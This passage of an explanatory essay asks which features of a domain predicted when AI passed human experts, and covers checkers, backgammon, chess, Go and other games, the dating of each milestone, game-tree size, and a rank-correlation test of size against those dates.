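# Which Features of a Domain Predicted When AI Surpassed Human Experts

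## The question and the five candidate features

Artificial intelligence (AI) passed the best human players at checkers in the 1990s and at the board game Go in 2016, but it has still not passed the best people at some kinds of work. A rule that explained this order would help predict which kinds come next, and predictions by specialists in each field have not been reliable. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, experts in computer games still thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away, according to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*.

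Another approach starts from the field of work. A *domain feature* is a property of a field that a forecaster can state before any AI masters it, such as whether the players can see the whole board or how soon they learn of a mistake. The question is whether five obvious candidates predicted the order in which AI surpassed the experts: perfect information, fixed rules, stationarity, fast feedback and an available simulator. *Surpassing the experts* means doing a defined task better than the best human specialists, under conditions those specialists accept as normal, in a sample large enough to rule out luck.

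The year AI surpassed human experts is much easier to date in checkers than in stock picking. In 1994 Marion Tinsley, the human checkers champion, resigned his title to Chinook, a University of Alberta program, partway through a match. Tinsley was ill and all six games had been draws, so one could argue for a later year. But Chinook did not lose a game between then and its retirement in 1997, when its rating was 200 points above the best human's, enough to win about three quarters of the points in a match. No year has comparable support for stock picking, because there is no champion to beat and a good run may be luck.

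A checkers player can see everything they need on the board, winning positions stay winning over time, the game ends within hours, and a computer can play it out exactly. A stock picker cannot see what other investors hold or plan, and patterns in prices fade as people trade on them. No program can replay the market to show what would have happened if the picker had bought something else.

Comparing checkers with stock picking gives almost no evidence about which feature matters. Checkers has all five features, while stock picking has only fixed rules, since an exchange publishes its rules and a return is a number. Any one of the other four could therefore explain the whole difference in outcome. Separating the features' effects requires domains that have some of them but not others.

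### What each feature means

A domain has *perfect information* when every player can see the full state of the game. Checkers is an example. Poker is not, because each player holds cards that the others cannot see.

*Fixed rules* means that an unchanging written text settles what is allowed and what counts as success. Chess qualifies, but looking after cattle does not, because no such text defines success. *Sage Against the Machine*, an essay on a seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, points out that a healthy cow eats plenty but also walks steadily and milks well, so it is unclear what an algorithm should aim for.

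In a *stationary domain*, the patterns learned from past cases still hold for new ones. Identifying dog breeds in photographs is close to stationary, whereas detecting email spam is not, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filters. Spam filters still work well because, as Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) explain in *What can machine learning do?*, new emails arrive faster than spam changes, so retraining keeps up. Stationarity is therefore a matter of degree, and the useful measure is how fast the domain changes relative to how fast new data arrive.

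*Feedback speed* is the time between an action and a reliable signal of how good it was. A programmer with thorough test cases gets that signal in seconds. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a novel diet, which would take years to check. A share price moves moments after a purchase, but the movement is not reliable feedback because it is almost no guide to whether the purchase was wise.

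A *simulator* is a program that reproduces a domain well enough for an AI to practise in it at little expense. It has to supply the AI with observations, play out the consequences of each action, and score the result. Go has perfect simulators, but hiring has none because no program can play out the career that a rejected applicant would have had.

### Features that are easy to confuse

Chance is different from hidden information. Backgammon has dice, but both players see every piece and know the odds of every roll. It has perfect information under the definition above because the players can see every possible continuation, even though they don't know which one will occur. Some game theorists don't apply the term to such games, because nobody sees a roll before it happens. The difference between chance and hidden information affects how a program can choose its moves. In backgammon, it can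 value a position by averaging over rolls of known probability. In poker, the right bet depends on what the opponent holds, which the program must infer from earlier bets that may have been meant to mislead.

Knowing the rules is also different from seeing the state of play. *Task Environments*, Alex's notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, gives the example of solitaire, where the player knows all the rules but cannot see all the cards.

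A domain can have fixed rules without being stationary. The rules of poker stay the same throughout a session, but players change how they play. A strong player may look cautious early on and then exploit that impression once the others have come to rely on it, so a pattern learned early in the session becomes misleading later. Conversely, faces look much the same from year to year, although nobody can write down the rules for recognising them (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell).

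Confusing a simulator with a set of rules is probably the mix-up that harms forecasts most. In a board game the two are equivalent, because applying the rules to a position gives the complete and correct next position. Elsewhere, a domain can have one without the other. Football has a short set of written laws, but a program containing only those laws could not work out where a ball will bounce. In engineering, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe design software that produced a heat exchanger better than any human design. It had no rulebook of permitted moves, but it succeeded because a simulator could evaluate each candidate's weight, strength and cooling rate. Simulators also vary in quality, and *Sage Against the Machine* describes transferring what an algorithm has learned in a virtual setting to the real one as "rarely straightforward".

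### Four ways machines reached expert level

The features that matter should depend on how machines reach expert level, which they have done in four main ways: search, learning from archives, self-play, and further training of general-purpose models on checkable tasks. The landmark results from the first three date from before 2025, and the fourth is the current method.

**Search.** A search program looks ahead from the current position and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. It generates every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions at the far end. It passes the scores back assuming that it will pick the highest on its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest, which is why the procedure is called *minimax*. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips any branch that cannot affect the choice. *Mastering Chess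 and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation was a weighted sum of features that people had designed, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second.

Search of this kind should need fixed rules, so that the program can generate the moves, and perfect information, so that it has a definite position to start from. It needs no past cases. Stationarity matters little, because a program that works from the rules has few learned patterns that could become outdated. The game must also be small enough for looking ahead to help, and size is not one of the five features. Go had too many moves for programs to try them all, and they improved sharply only after 2006, with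 Monte Carlo tree search, which samples lines of play and, in Plaat's words, works by "deliberately missing moves".

**Learning from labelled archives.** A *labelled archive* is a large collection of past cases with the right answer, or label, attached to each. The program, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, receives a case and produces an answer. The training procedure compares this answer with the label and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the archive, the developers test the program on cases it was not trained on.

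The source of the labels limits what the method can achieve. A network trained on doctors' labels for photographs of skin learns to agree with doctors, but one trained on the results of later biopsies can become more accurate than they are. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell cite skin cancer as a case where this happened. Perfect information, written rules and a simulator should matter little here. Feedback can be slow, as long as someone has already collected and stored the results. Stationarity should matter a great deal, because the method applies patterns from past data to future cases. The archive of labeled examples is not one of the five features, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

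**Reinforcement learning with self-play.** Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward. In *self-play* a program improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, began with random moves and no knowledge except the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. A tree search guided by those outputs looks ahead and returns improved move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, from which the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules supply the true result $z$, which is $-1$ for a loss, $0$ for a draw and $+1$ for a win. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

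$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared term penalises wrong forecasts of the game's result. The middle term pulls the network's first guess towards the moves the search preferred, and the last term keeps the weights small. The improved network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish.

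Here the simulator should be indispensable because it supplies all the data, and a clear score at the end of each game should be too. According to *Sage Against the Machine*, Timothy Lillicrap, one of AlphaZero's developers, gave four conditions at the Stockholm seminar: a well-defined reward, lots of relevant data, well-specified episodes, and freedom to try different actions. According to the essay, these are close to the conditions under which human experts develop sound intuition. Lillicrap did not list perfect information. AlphaZero's tree search relied on it, but Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, count poker and Stratego, which have hidden information, among the successes of self-play. In their view, self-play did not carry over from simulators to open-ended problems "with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards".

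**General-purpose models trained further on checkable tasks.** A *general-purpose model* is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The familiar kind first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on *checkable tasks*, whose answers a program can judge right or wrong quickly, cheaply and reliably. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and the program compares that answer with the known one. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training makes the kinds of output that earned a 1 more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It appeals to developers because it doesn't need the human feedback that earlier training of this sort relied on, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the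 field every year, dates the method's rise to OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024 and found that nearly every other major laboratory was using it by the end of 2025.

A list of features can also go out of date quickly. In 2017 Brynjolfsson and Mitchell gave eight criteria for tasks suited to machine learning, one of which was that the task should not need long chains of reasoning. They added that they were describing the methods dominant at the time. That caveat was wise, because training on checkable tasks improves a model's ability to carry out long chains of reasoning.

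Fast feedback should be close to the whole requirement here. Wei proposes a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He notes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by Wei's own account, tests that are hard to verify are less likely to become popular, so the sample mostly excludes tasks that could have counted against the law. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison quotes, calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" for this kind of programming. He says the practice environment must let the AI start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. These requirements make up most of the definition of a simulator. For software, where running the code is both the practice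 and the check, fast feedback and an available simulator may be impossible to separate.

### The order of work

If each method needs different features, no single feature should predict the whole order, and the features that matter should change as the methods do. Checking this starts with accurate dates, because an error in one can reverse the order of two fields. Each feature then needs testing separately, on the cases that reveal most about it, and then together with the others, since a feature can look predictive only because it tends to occur alongside another. In checkers, for example, all five occur together. Forecasts come last, and the hardest concern open-ended work in changing conditions, where most of the five features are weak or absent.

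## Fixing the date at which a machine passed the experts

There is support for both 1979 and about 2000 as the year a program overtook the best backgammon players, and for both 1997 and 2006 in chess. Gaps this large can change the order in which machines passed the experts, which the five features are supposed to explain. Most of the disagreement comes from four choices: which humans the machine has to beat, how much play counts as a test, under what conditions, and whether the test covers one task or a whole job.

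### Four choices that move the date

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts the score between them. A player who is $d$ points ahead can expect this share of the points:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score about 64% against the lower-rated opponent. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI progress, gives ratings of around 800 for a beginner and 1500 for an average player, and a human record of 2882. By the early 1980s a chess machine called Belle had earned the title of US master, which put it far above the average player. AI Impacts dates the first program rated above the best human to 2006, more than twenty years later.

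The length of the contest matters because the weaker side often wins a short one. Two equal chess players who draw half their games each have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match, so a win is weak evidence that the winner is stronger. The problem is worse in backgammon because of the dice.

Changing the conditions can reverse a result. In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones as a handicap. Lee Se-dol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, described his later games against AI in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. He lost even with a two-stone start, but narrowly won once when the AI had 20 seconds for its moves and he had unlimited time.

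*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports machine learning researchers' estimates of when AI would be able to do particular tasks and whole jobs. The researchers considered 32 milestones, each of which meant matching or beating human experts at one thing, and expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years. They were asked separately about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives only when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because that standard includes cost and covers every task, a machine may beat the experts at one task many years before it can replace them. The gap is small in competitive games, where winning is most of the job, and much larger in medicine, where reading one kind of scan is only part of a radiologist's work.

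### Backgammon, checkers and chess

In 1979 BKG 9.8, a backgammon program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, beat Luigi Villa, the newly crowned world champion, 7–1 in an exhibition match for $5,000. The program won four of the five games and gained its remaining points from doubling, which lets players raise the stake during a game.

Berliner then went through the moves and concluded that Villa had played better. The program missed the best play in eight of the 73 positions where it had a real choice, whereas Villa made the technically correct play almost every time. Over five games, luck with the dice had outweighed the difference in skill.

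In 1998, the world champion Malcolm Davis beat TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM had trained by self-play. The match ran to 100 games over three days to reduce the role of luck, and Davis won by eight points, less than a tenth of a point per game. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the games and reached the similar conclusion that the program may have played at a superhuman level, apart from one terrible decision in game 16 to redouble the stake to 8. At that stake, a single game was worth at least as much as the final margin of the match. Their agreement carries some weight because Tesauro had built the program and Davis had just beaten it.

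The program that won in 1979 was probably weaker than its human opponent, and the one that lost in 1998 may have been stronger, so neither result gives a good date. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) credits superhuman backgammon to Snowie and GNU Backgammon, two programs that improved on TD-Gammon's algorithm between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. Based on this evidence, about 2000 is a reasonable date.

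Checkers attracted premature claims too. In the early 1960s a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won a single game against Robert Nealey, and many people concluded that computers had solved checkers. IBM had advertised Nealey as one of the country's best players, but he had not yet won the Connecticut championship. In the late 1970s a team at Duke University believed that its program was among the ten best players in the world. Marion Tinsley, the champion, disagreed, and attempts to arrange a match failed.

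Chinook, a more serious challenger, qualified in 1990 to play for the human world title. When the checkers federations refused to sanction the match, the organisers created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won the first contest, a 40-game match in 1992, by four wins to two. The 1994 rematch produced six draws before Tinsley withdrew, which is evidence that the two were roughly equal. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* concludes only that Chinook "appears to have been close to as good as the best player".

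The evidence that Chinook was better than any human came from its unbeaten run and rating lead over the next three years. But Tinsley, who had been well ahead of the other human players, died eight months after withdrawing, so Chinook's lead was only over those who remained. Researchers removed the doubt in 2007 by proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw and finding a strategy that guarantees at least a draw, so no human can beat a program that follows it.

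Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997 in a match of only six games, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Matches for the human title had until then usually run to at least 16 games. If half of games are drawn, as they were in this match, a machine exactly as good as Kasparov would win a six-game match about 39% of the time. A year earlier Kasparov had beaten a previous version with three wins, one loss and two draws, so he was a point ahead over the two matches.

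*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) nevertheless counts Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance. AI Impacts prefers 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list while the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. By the formula above, a player with a 51-point lead should score about 57%. The two ratings come from separate lists, one for programs and one for people, and a gap that small could partly reflect differences between their scales. That doubt was gone by 2024, when the best engine was rated 3643 and, by the DeepMind researchers' calculation, would be expected to win 98.8% of the time against the strongest human player ever.

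### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts has also estimated how long machines took to get from beginner level to the level of the best humans. The estimates are about 49 years for chess (1957 to 2006), about 38 for checkers (1956 to 1994), more than 30 for Go (before 1987 to 2017), and three for image classification (2012 to 2015).

The evidence for the starting dates is weak. For chess, AI Impacts took the 800-point rating of a 1957 program from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who appears to give no source for it. For draughts, it used a 1956 television demonstration of Samuel's program. Part of the evidence that the program could play at beginner level was that IBM's share price reportedly rose after a showing to shareholders. AI Impacts calls its draughts data "somewhat unreliable" because it found discrepancies in the Wikipedia articles that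 supplied most of it. Early Go programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings. Their levels are informed guesses, some by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program.

The end dates do not all use the same standard. The chess date comes from a rating list and the draughts date from a match. If both dates came from famous matches, chess would have taken 40 years instead of 49, and the gap between chess and draughts would shrink from 11 years to 2.

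The human range in image classification was narrow to begin with, which helps explain why the field looks like an outlier. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses five volunteers to set the bottom of the range and one practised annotator to set the top. The volunteers' accuracy ran from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. The 2012 program that marks the start of the crossing was 84.7% accurate, better than the median volunteer but worse than the best. Nobody competes professionally at sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and a lifetime of practice might have raised the top of the range considerably.

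The date for Go has to be inferred. AlphaGo won all three of its games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but three games are very few. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) therefore also uses a later result. In October 2017 DeepMind announced a new version that had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should have won more than half. The May version had just beaten him three times, so this conclusion is probably right. It does assume that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats another should also do better than that player against a third, and Go programs have since provided a striking exception.

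### Human wins after the machines had passed

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, though it could query KataGo's network during its search to predict replies. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

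Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into forming a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late. People can learn this strategy. One member of the team, playing without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero, and to win 14 of 15 games against a third.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, and none worked. KataGo's developer had added ring positions to its practice games, yet a newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched 65,536 steps for each move. The team then trained a copy of KataGo for nine rounds against a series of new adversaries. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train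 that copy, beat it in 81% of games at a lower search setting. Replacing the type of neural network did not help. The researchers suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see the positions that would expose the fault.

These were legal wins on an even board, so they are harder to dismiss than wins with a handicap. Whether they invalidate the 2017 date depends on what the date measures. Tseng and colleagues distinguish *average-case* performance from *worst-case* performance, which is how a program does against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses. Go programs have been ahead of the best professionals on average since 2017, but the programs of 2024 were still behind in the worst case, since a person who knew the trick could beat them. The average case is the right one for dating ordinary expert work. The worst case matters more when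 choosing a system to detect fraud, because opponents will look for its blind spots.

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting every game with two extra stones. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) does not mention this handicap. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, put the stones' value at about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game plus 30-second counts, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.

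Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. He won both by avoiding fights and protecting his initial lead. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), his estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game was 99%. His loss in the first game shows that a human can lose to this opponent despite such an estimate.

Shin's win was still an achievement. KataGo had previously dominated professionals while giving them two stones, according to the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as quoted by 观察者网. But a handicap match measures the gap between players, and this one suggests that KataGo was around two stones stronger than the best human under those time limits. Go Magic's course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the match used a handicap because humans can no longer compete with top AI on even terms.

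### An earliest claimed date and a defensible date

Each domain gets two dates because no single year settles these cases. The *earliest claimed date* is the year of the first result that people have credibly cited as a machine beating the best human specialists. The result has to involve a top specialist, which rules out Samuel's game against Nealey. The *defensible date* is the first year by which the evidence met the full definition of surpassing the experts. That evidence can come from a long match, a rating lead, or a careful analysis of the moves.

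Human wins with a handicap or through a machine's blind spot do not change either date, but the blind-spot wins are a reason to say that the machine is ahead only on average.

| Game | Earliest claimed date | Defensible date | Evidence for the defensible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1979 (BKG 9.8 against Villa) | About 2000 | TD-Gammon's near-even match in 1998, followed by stronger programs |
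| Checkers | 1994 (Tinsley's withdrawal) | 1997 | Three years without a loss and a 200-point lead |
| Chess | 1997 (Deep Blue against Kasparov) | 2006 | Rybka's rating above the best human's |
| Go | 2016 (AlphaGo against Lee) | 2017 | Three wins over Ke Jie, then a version that beat that one 89–11 |

If the date ranges of two domains overlap, their order is unknown, and predicting that order should not count in a feature's favor. By this rule, Go came last of the four, and checkers came before chess or at the same time. Backgammon came before both or between them, depending on which date one accepts.

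## Testing perfect information and size: board and card games

Go was the last of the four games dated above that machines mastered, and it is also by far the largest. Size is not one of the five features, but a test of perfect information has to account for it. If machines mastered a card game late, the cause could be the hidden cards or the number of ways the game can be played.

In his 1994 doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis described 15 games by four properties: perfect information, convergence, sudden death and complexity.

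Allis used "perfect information" in the sense defined earlier, except that he classed backgammon as a game of imperfect information because the dice determine which moves come next.

A game *converges* if the number of possible positions shrinks as play goes on, as in checkers, where captures remove pieces. Othello diverges, because every move adds a disc. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, does neither, because players can put captured pieces back on the board. Convergence makes it easier to work backwards from the end of the game and store the correct result for every late position. By 1994 Chinook had stored these results for every checkers position with seven pieces or fewer.

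*Sudden death* means that a certain pattern, such as five stones in a row in go-moku, ends the game at once. Othello has no such pattern and usually lasts until the board is nearly full.

### Two measures of size

People usually mean complexity when they talk about a game's size, and Allis measured it in two ways. *State-space complexity* is the number of legal positions reachable from the start. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, which gives $3^9 = 19{,}683$ arrangements. Players take turns, so there must be as many crosses as noughts or one more, which leaves 6,046. Excluding positions that could arise only if play continued after a win reduces the total to 5,478.

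Counting legal positions exactly is impractical for most serious games, so Allis tested a sampling method on tic-tac-toe. He drew 1,000 arrangements at random, checked what fraction were legal, and multiplied that fraction by 19,683, the total number of arrangements. Ten runs gave estimates between 4,920 and 5,983, with an average of 5,479. A similar analysis of Othello gave about $10^{28}$ positions.

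*Game-tree complexity* is the number of end positions a search must examine to settle the game. Allis approximated it as $b^d$, where $b$ is the average number of legal moves and $d$ is the average number of moves in a game, counting each player's moves separately. Tic-tac-toe has nine first moves, then eight replies, and so on, so the estimate is $9! = 362{,}880$. This is far more than the game's 5,478 positions because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. The estimate is $35^{80}$, or about $10^{123}$, for chess and $250^{150}$, or about $10^{360}$, for Go.

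A program does not have to search the whole tree to beat a person, but the number of moves per turn limits how far ahead it can look. With alpha-beta pruning and ideally ordered moves, a program that examines $N$ positions reaches a depth of about

$$D = \frac{2\log N}{\log b}$$

At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, a program with three minutes per move can examine $N = 3.6 \times 10^{10}$ positions. It can look about 47 moves ahead in checkers, 14 in chess and 9 in Go. The checkers search goes deepest because the average position has only 2.8 legal moves. These depths are two thirds of a typical checkers game, a sixth of a chess game and 6% of a Go game. They are upper limits because real programs order their moves imperfectly.

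### Forecasts made in 1990 for the year 2000

Allis's thesis also reproduces forecasts that he and his colleagues made in 1990 about how strong programs would be in 2000. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2018) explains the categories. "Over champion" means definitely better than the best human, "world champion" means equal to the best human, and "grand master" means better than most players. A game is *solved* when somebody has worked out the result of perfect play from the starting position.

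Qubic is four-in-a-row played in a 4×4×4 cube, awari is an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, and renju is a form of go-moku that bars the first player from making certain moves.

| Game | Forecast for 2000 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-four | Solved | Solution in 1988 | Right |
| Qubic | Solved | Solution in 1980 | Right |
| Go-moku | Solved | Solution in 1992 | Right |
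| Nine men's morris | Solved | Solution in 1993 | Right |
| Awari | Solved | Solution in 2002 | Two years too early |
| Checkers | Over champion | Chinook clearly ahead by 1997 | Right |
| Othello | Over champion | Logistello beat the world champion 6–0 in 1997 | Right |
| Backgammon | Over champion | Programs ahead by about 2000 | Probably right |
| Scrabble | Over champion | Maven beat a leading player in 1998 | Probably right |
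| Renju | Over champion | Solution in 2000, without the professional opening rules | Probably right |
| Chess | World champion | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | Right |
| Draughts (10×10) | World champion | A former champion still beat a strong program in 2012 | Doubtful |
| Chinese chess | Grand master | Professional 7-dan level in 2007 | Doubtful |
| Bridge | Grand master | No win over champions at the full game by 2022 | Doubtful |
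| Go | Amateur | Still at amateur level in 2008 | Right |

Eight forecasts were right, three were probably right, and the other four were too early or doubtful. This record slightly overstates the forecasters' skill. They already knew that connect-four had been solved, Oren Patashnik had solved qubic ten years earlier without their noticing, and Othello programs had been playing at the champion's level since 1980. The forecasts for go-moku, nine men's morris, checkers and chess were harder to make, and all four came true.

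The forecasts relied on judgement rather than a formula, so their success is evidence of Allis's skill as a forecaster more than of any feature's predictive power. In 1994 he was unsure whether chess champions would lose within a decade, and he expected humans to stay ahead at bridge and Go for at least that long. He thought the main obstacle was that programs could not gain experience. A novice who had played a few hundred games of Go could beat the best programs because the novice had learned which shapes were good, and the programs could not make up for this by searching. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, did learn from games, which supports his explanation.

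### Size and the order of the board games

Testing the effect of size directly requires games that are otherwise alike. Checkers, Othello, chess, Chinese chess, shogi and Go are all two-player games of perfect information without dice, and Hsu gives an estimate of game-tree complexity for each.

The dates below are the earliest claimed, and they vary in quality. The date for checkers is 1994, when Tinsley withdrew, and for chess it is 1997, the year of Deep Blue's match. Othello's is also 1997, when Michael Buro's program Logistello won 6–0. The date for Go is March 2016, when AlphaGo won the first three games against Lee, lost the fourth (Fortune, *Striking Back Against the Machine*, 2016) and won the fifth. 羊城晚报 notes that Lee and Ke Jie both played the program without a handicap.

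The dates when programs surpassed human experts at Chinese chess and shogi are less certain. In August 2006 programs running on an Inspur supercomputer beat a team of five Chinese grandmasters 11–9, but Xu Yinchuan, one of the strongest players, then drew both his games against the machine. In 2017 the shogi program Ponanza won both games of its match against Amahiko Sato, who held the prestigious Meijin title.

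The *rank correlation* measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. Othello and chess are tied on year, so each gets a rank of 2.5, the average of 2 and 3.

| Game | Game-tree complexity | Size rank | Date | Date rank | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | $10^{31}$ | 1 | 1994 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Othello | $10^{58}$ | 2 | 1997 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
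| Chess | $10^{123}$ | 3 | 1997 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chinese chess | $10^{150}$ | 4 | 2006 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shogi | $10^{226}$ | 5 | 2017 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Go | $10^{360}$ | 6 | 2016 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 2.5, and there are six games, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2.5}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.93$$

If size had nothing to do with the dates, a correlation at least this high would turn up about once in 120 random orderings.

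The result holds under stricter dating. The correlation is 0.97 using 1997 for checkers and Othello, 2006 for chess, a slightly later year for Chinese chess, and 2017 for shogi and Go. The order is uncertain for seven of the 15 pairs of games. Five of these, including checkers and chess, have date ranges that overlap or touch, and the other two involve Chinese chess, whose date is unclear because Hsu still described progress there as continuing. In each of the remaining eight pairs, machines mastered the larger game later.

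Six games is a very small sample, and the three largest are all East Asian. Allis thought Chinese chess programs lagged mainly because researchers had put less work into them, so some of the apparent effect of size could come from differences in research effort.

### Go-moku and draughts

Go-moku is an exception to the pattern of larger games being solved later. It has about $10^{105}$ positions, compared with roughly $10^{20}$ for checkers, and a game tree of $10^{70}$, compared with $10^{31}$. Yet Allis solved it in 1992, fifteen years before anyone solved checkers.

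Go-moku could be solved because a game can end suddenly. A player with four stones in a row threatens to win on the next move, so the opponent has to block. An attacker can therefore chain threats together, leaving the defender only a few sensible replies at each step. Allis's program looked for such chains first and ran an ordinary search only where it found none. It proved that the first player wins the free-style game, using about 12 days of processor time on eleven workstations running outside office hours. The search tree held 5.3 million positions, of which the proof needed only about 139,000, and the longest line ran to 35 moves.

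So the estimate of $10^{70}$ mostly counts moves that a good player can ignore. Hsu, following a 2002 survey by Jaap van den Herik and colleagues, concludes that game-tree complexity matters more than state-space complexity for solving a game. The two measures also affect which method works. Nine men's morris has a game tree of $10^{50}$ but only about $10^{10}$ positions, so a computer can store the result of every position that can arise after the opening. Go-moku has far too many positions for that, but a skilful search can cut its tree down.

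Solving a game is a much higher standard than surpassing the experts. Othello programs were already better than any person when Allis called the chances of solving the game in the near future "extremely remote".

Draughts on a 10×10 board is also a problem for size as a predictor. Its game tree, at $10^{54}$, is slightly smaller than Othello's, but in 1994 the best program, Truus, played at about the level of the 40th-ranked human. In 2012 the former world champion Alexander Schwarzman beat the program Maximus in a six-game match, with one win and five draws. If programs passed the best draughts players between 2012 and 2016, adding the game to the six above cuts the correlation from 0.93 to 0.74.

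Some of that delay may be only apparent. Strong draughts players draw most of their games, so a machine could be better for years without winning a short match. But the knowledge that experts bring to the game is also a plausible cause. Allis noted that human experts at checkers and draughts recognise patterns whose consequences are too far ahead for a program's search to find. Tinsley knew many checkers positions that a program could judge correctly only by looking 50 or more moves ahead. The size of a game tree does not measure how much of this knowledge a player needs.

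### Scrabble and poker

All the games in the correlation have perfect information, so they can't show whether perfect information matters. Scrabble is a useful first comparison because each player hides a rack of letters from the other and draws new ones at random.

Programs played Scrabble well. According to Allis, they held the official dictionaries in memory and scored each move by the points it earned, the opening it left for the opponent, and the usefulness of the letters kept back. Once no letters remain to draw, each player can work out what the other holds, and the program can search the rest of the game as it would in chess. In 1998 the program Maven beat Adam Logan, a leading tournament player, by nine games to five. A program only as strong as Logan would win at least nine of the 14 games 21% of the time, so the match does not prove that Maven was better, but it suggests that machines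 reached the top in Scrabble well before they did in Go.

Poker is harder because a player can profit by misleading the opponent. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and a player bets 100. The opponent can pay 100 to see the cards and stands to win the 200 chips now in the middle. If a fraction $q$ of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

$$200q - 100(1 - q)$$

This is zero when $q = 1/3$. The opponent should always call a player who bluffs more often than that and always fold to one who bluffs less often. At one third, neither response gains anything. A good player therefore has to mix bluffs and honest bets at random in the right proportion. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, and perfect-information games never require one.

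Ordinary search fails here because the value of a bluff depends on what the player would have done with other cards. A program can't work that out by looking ahead from the hand it holds.

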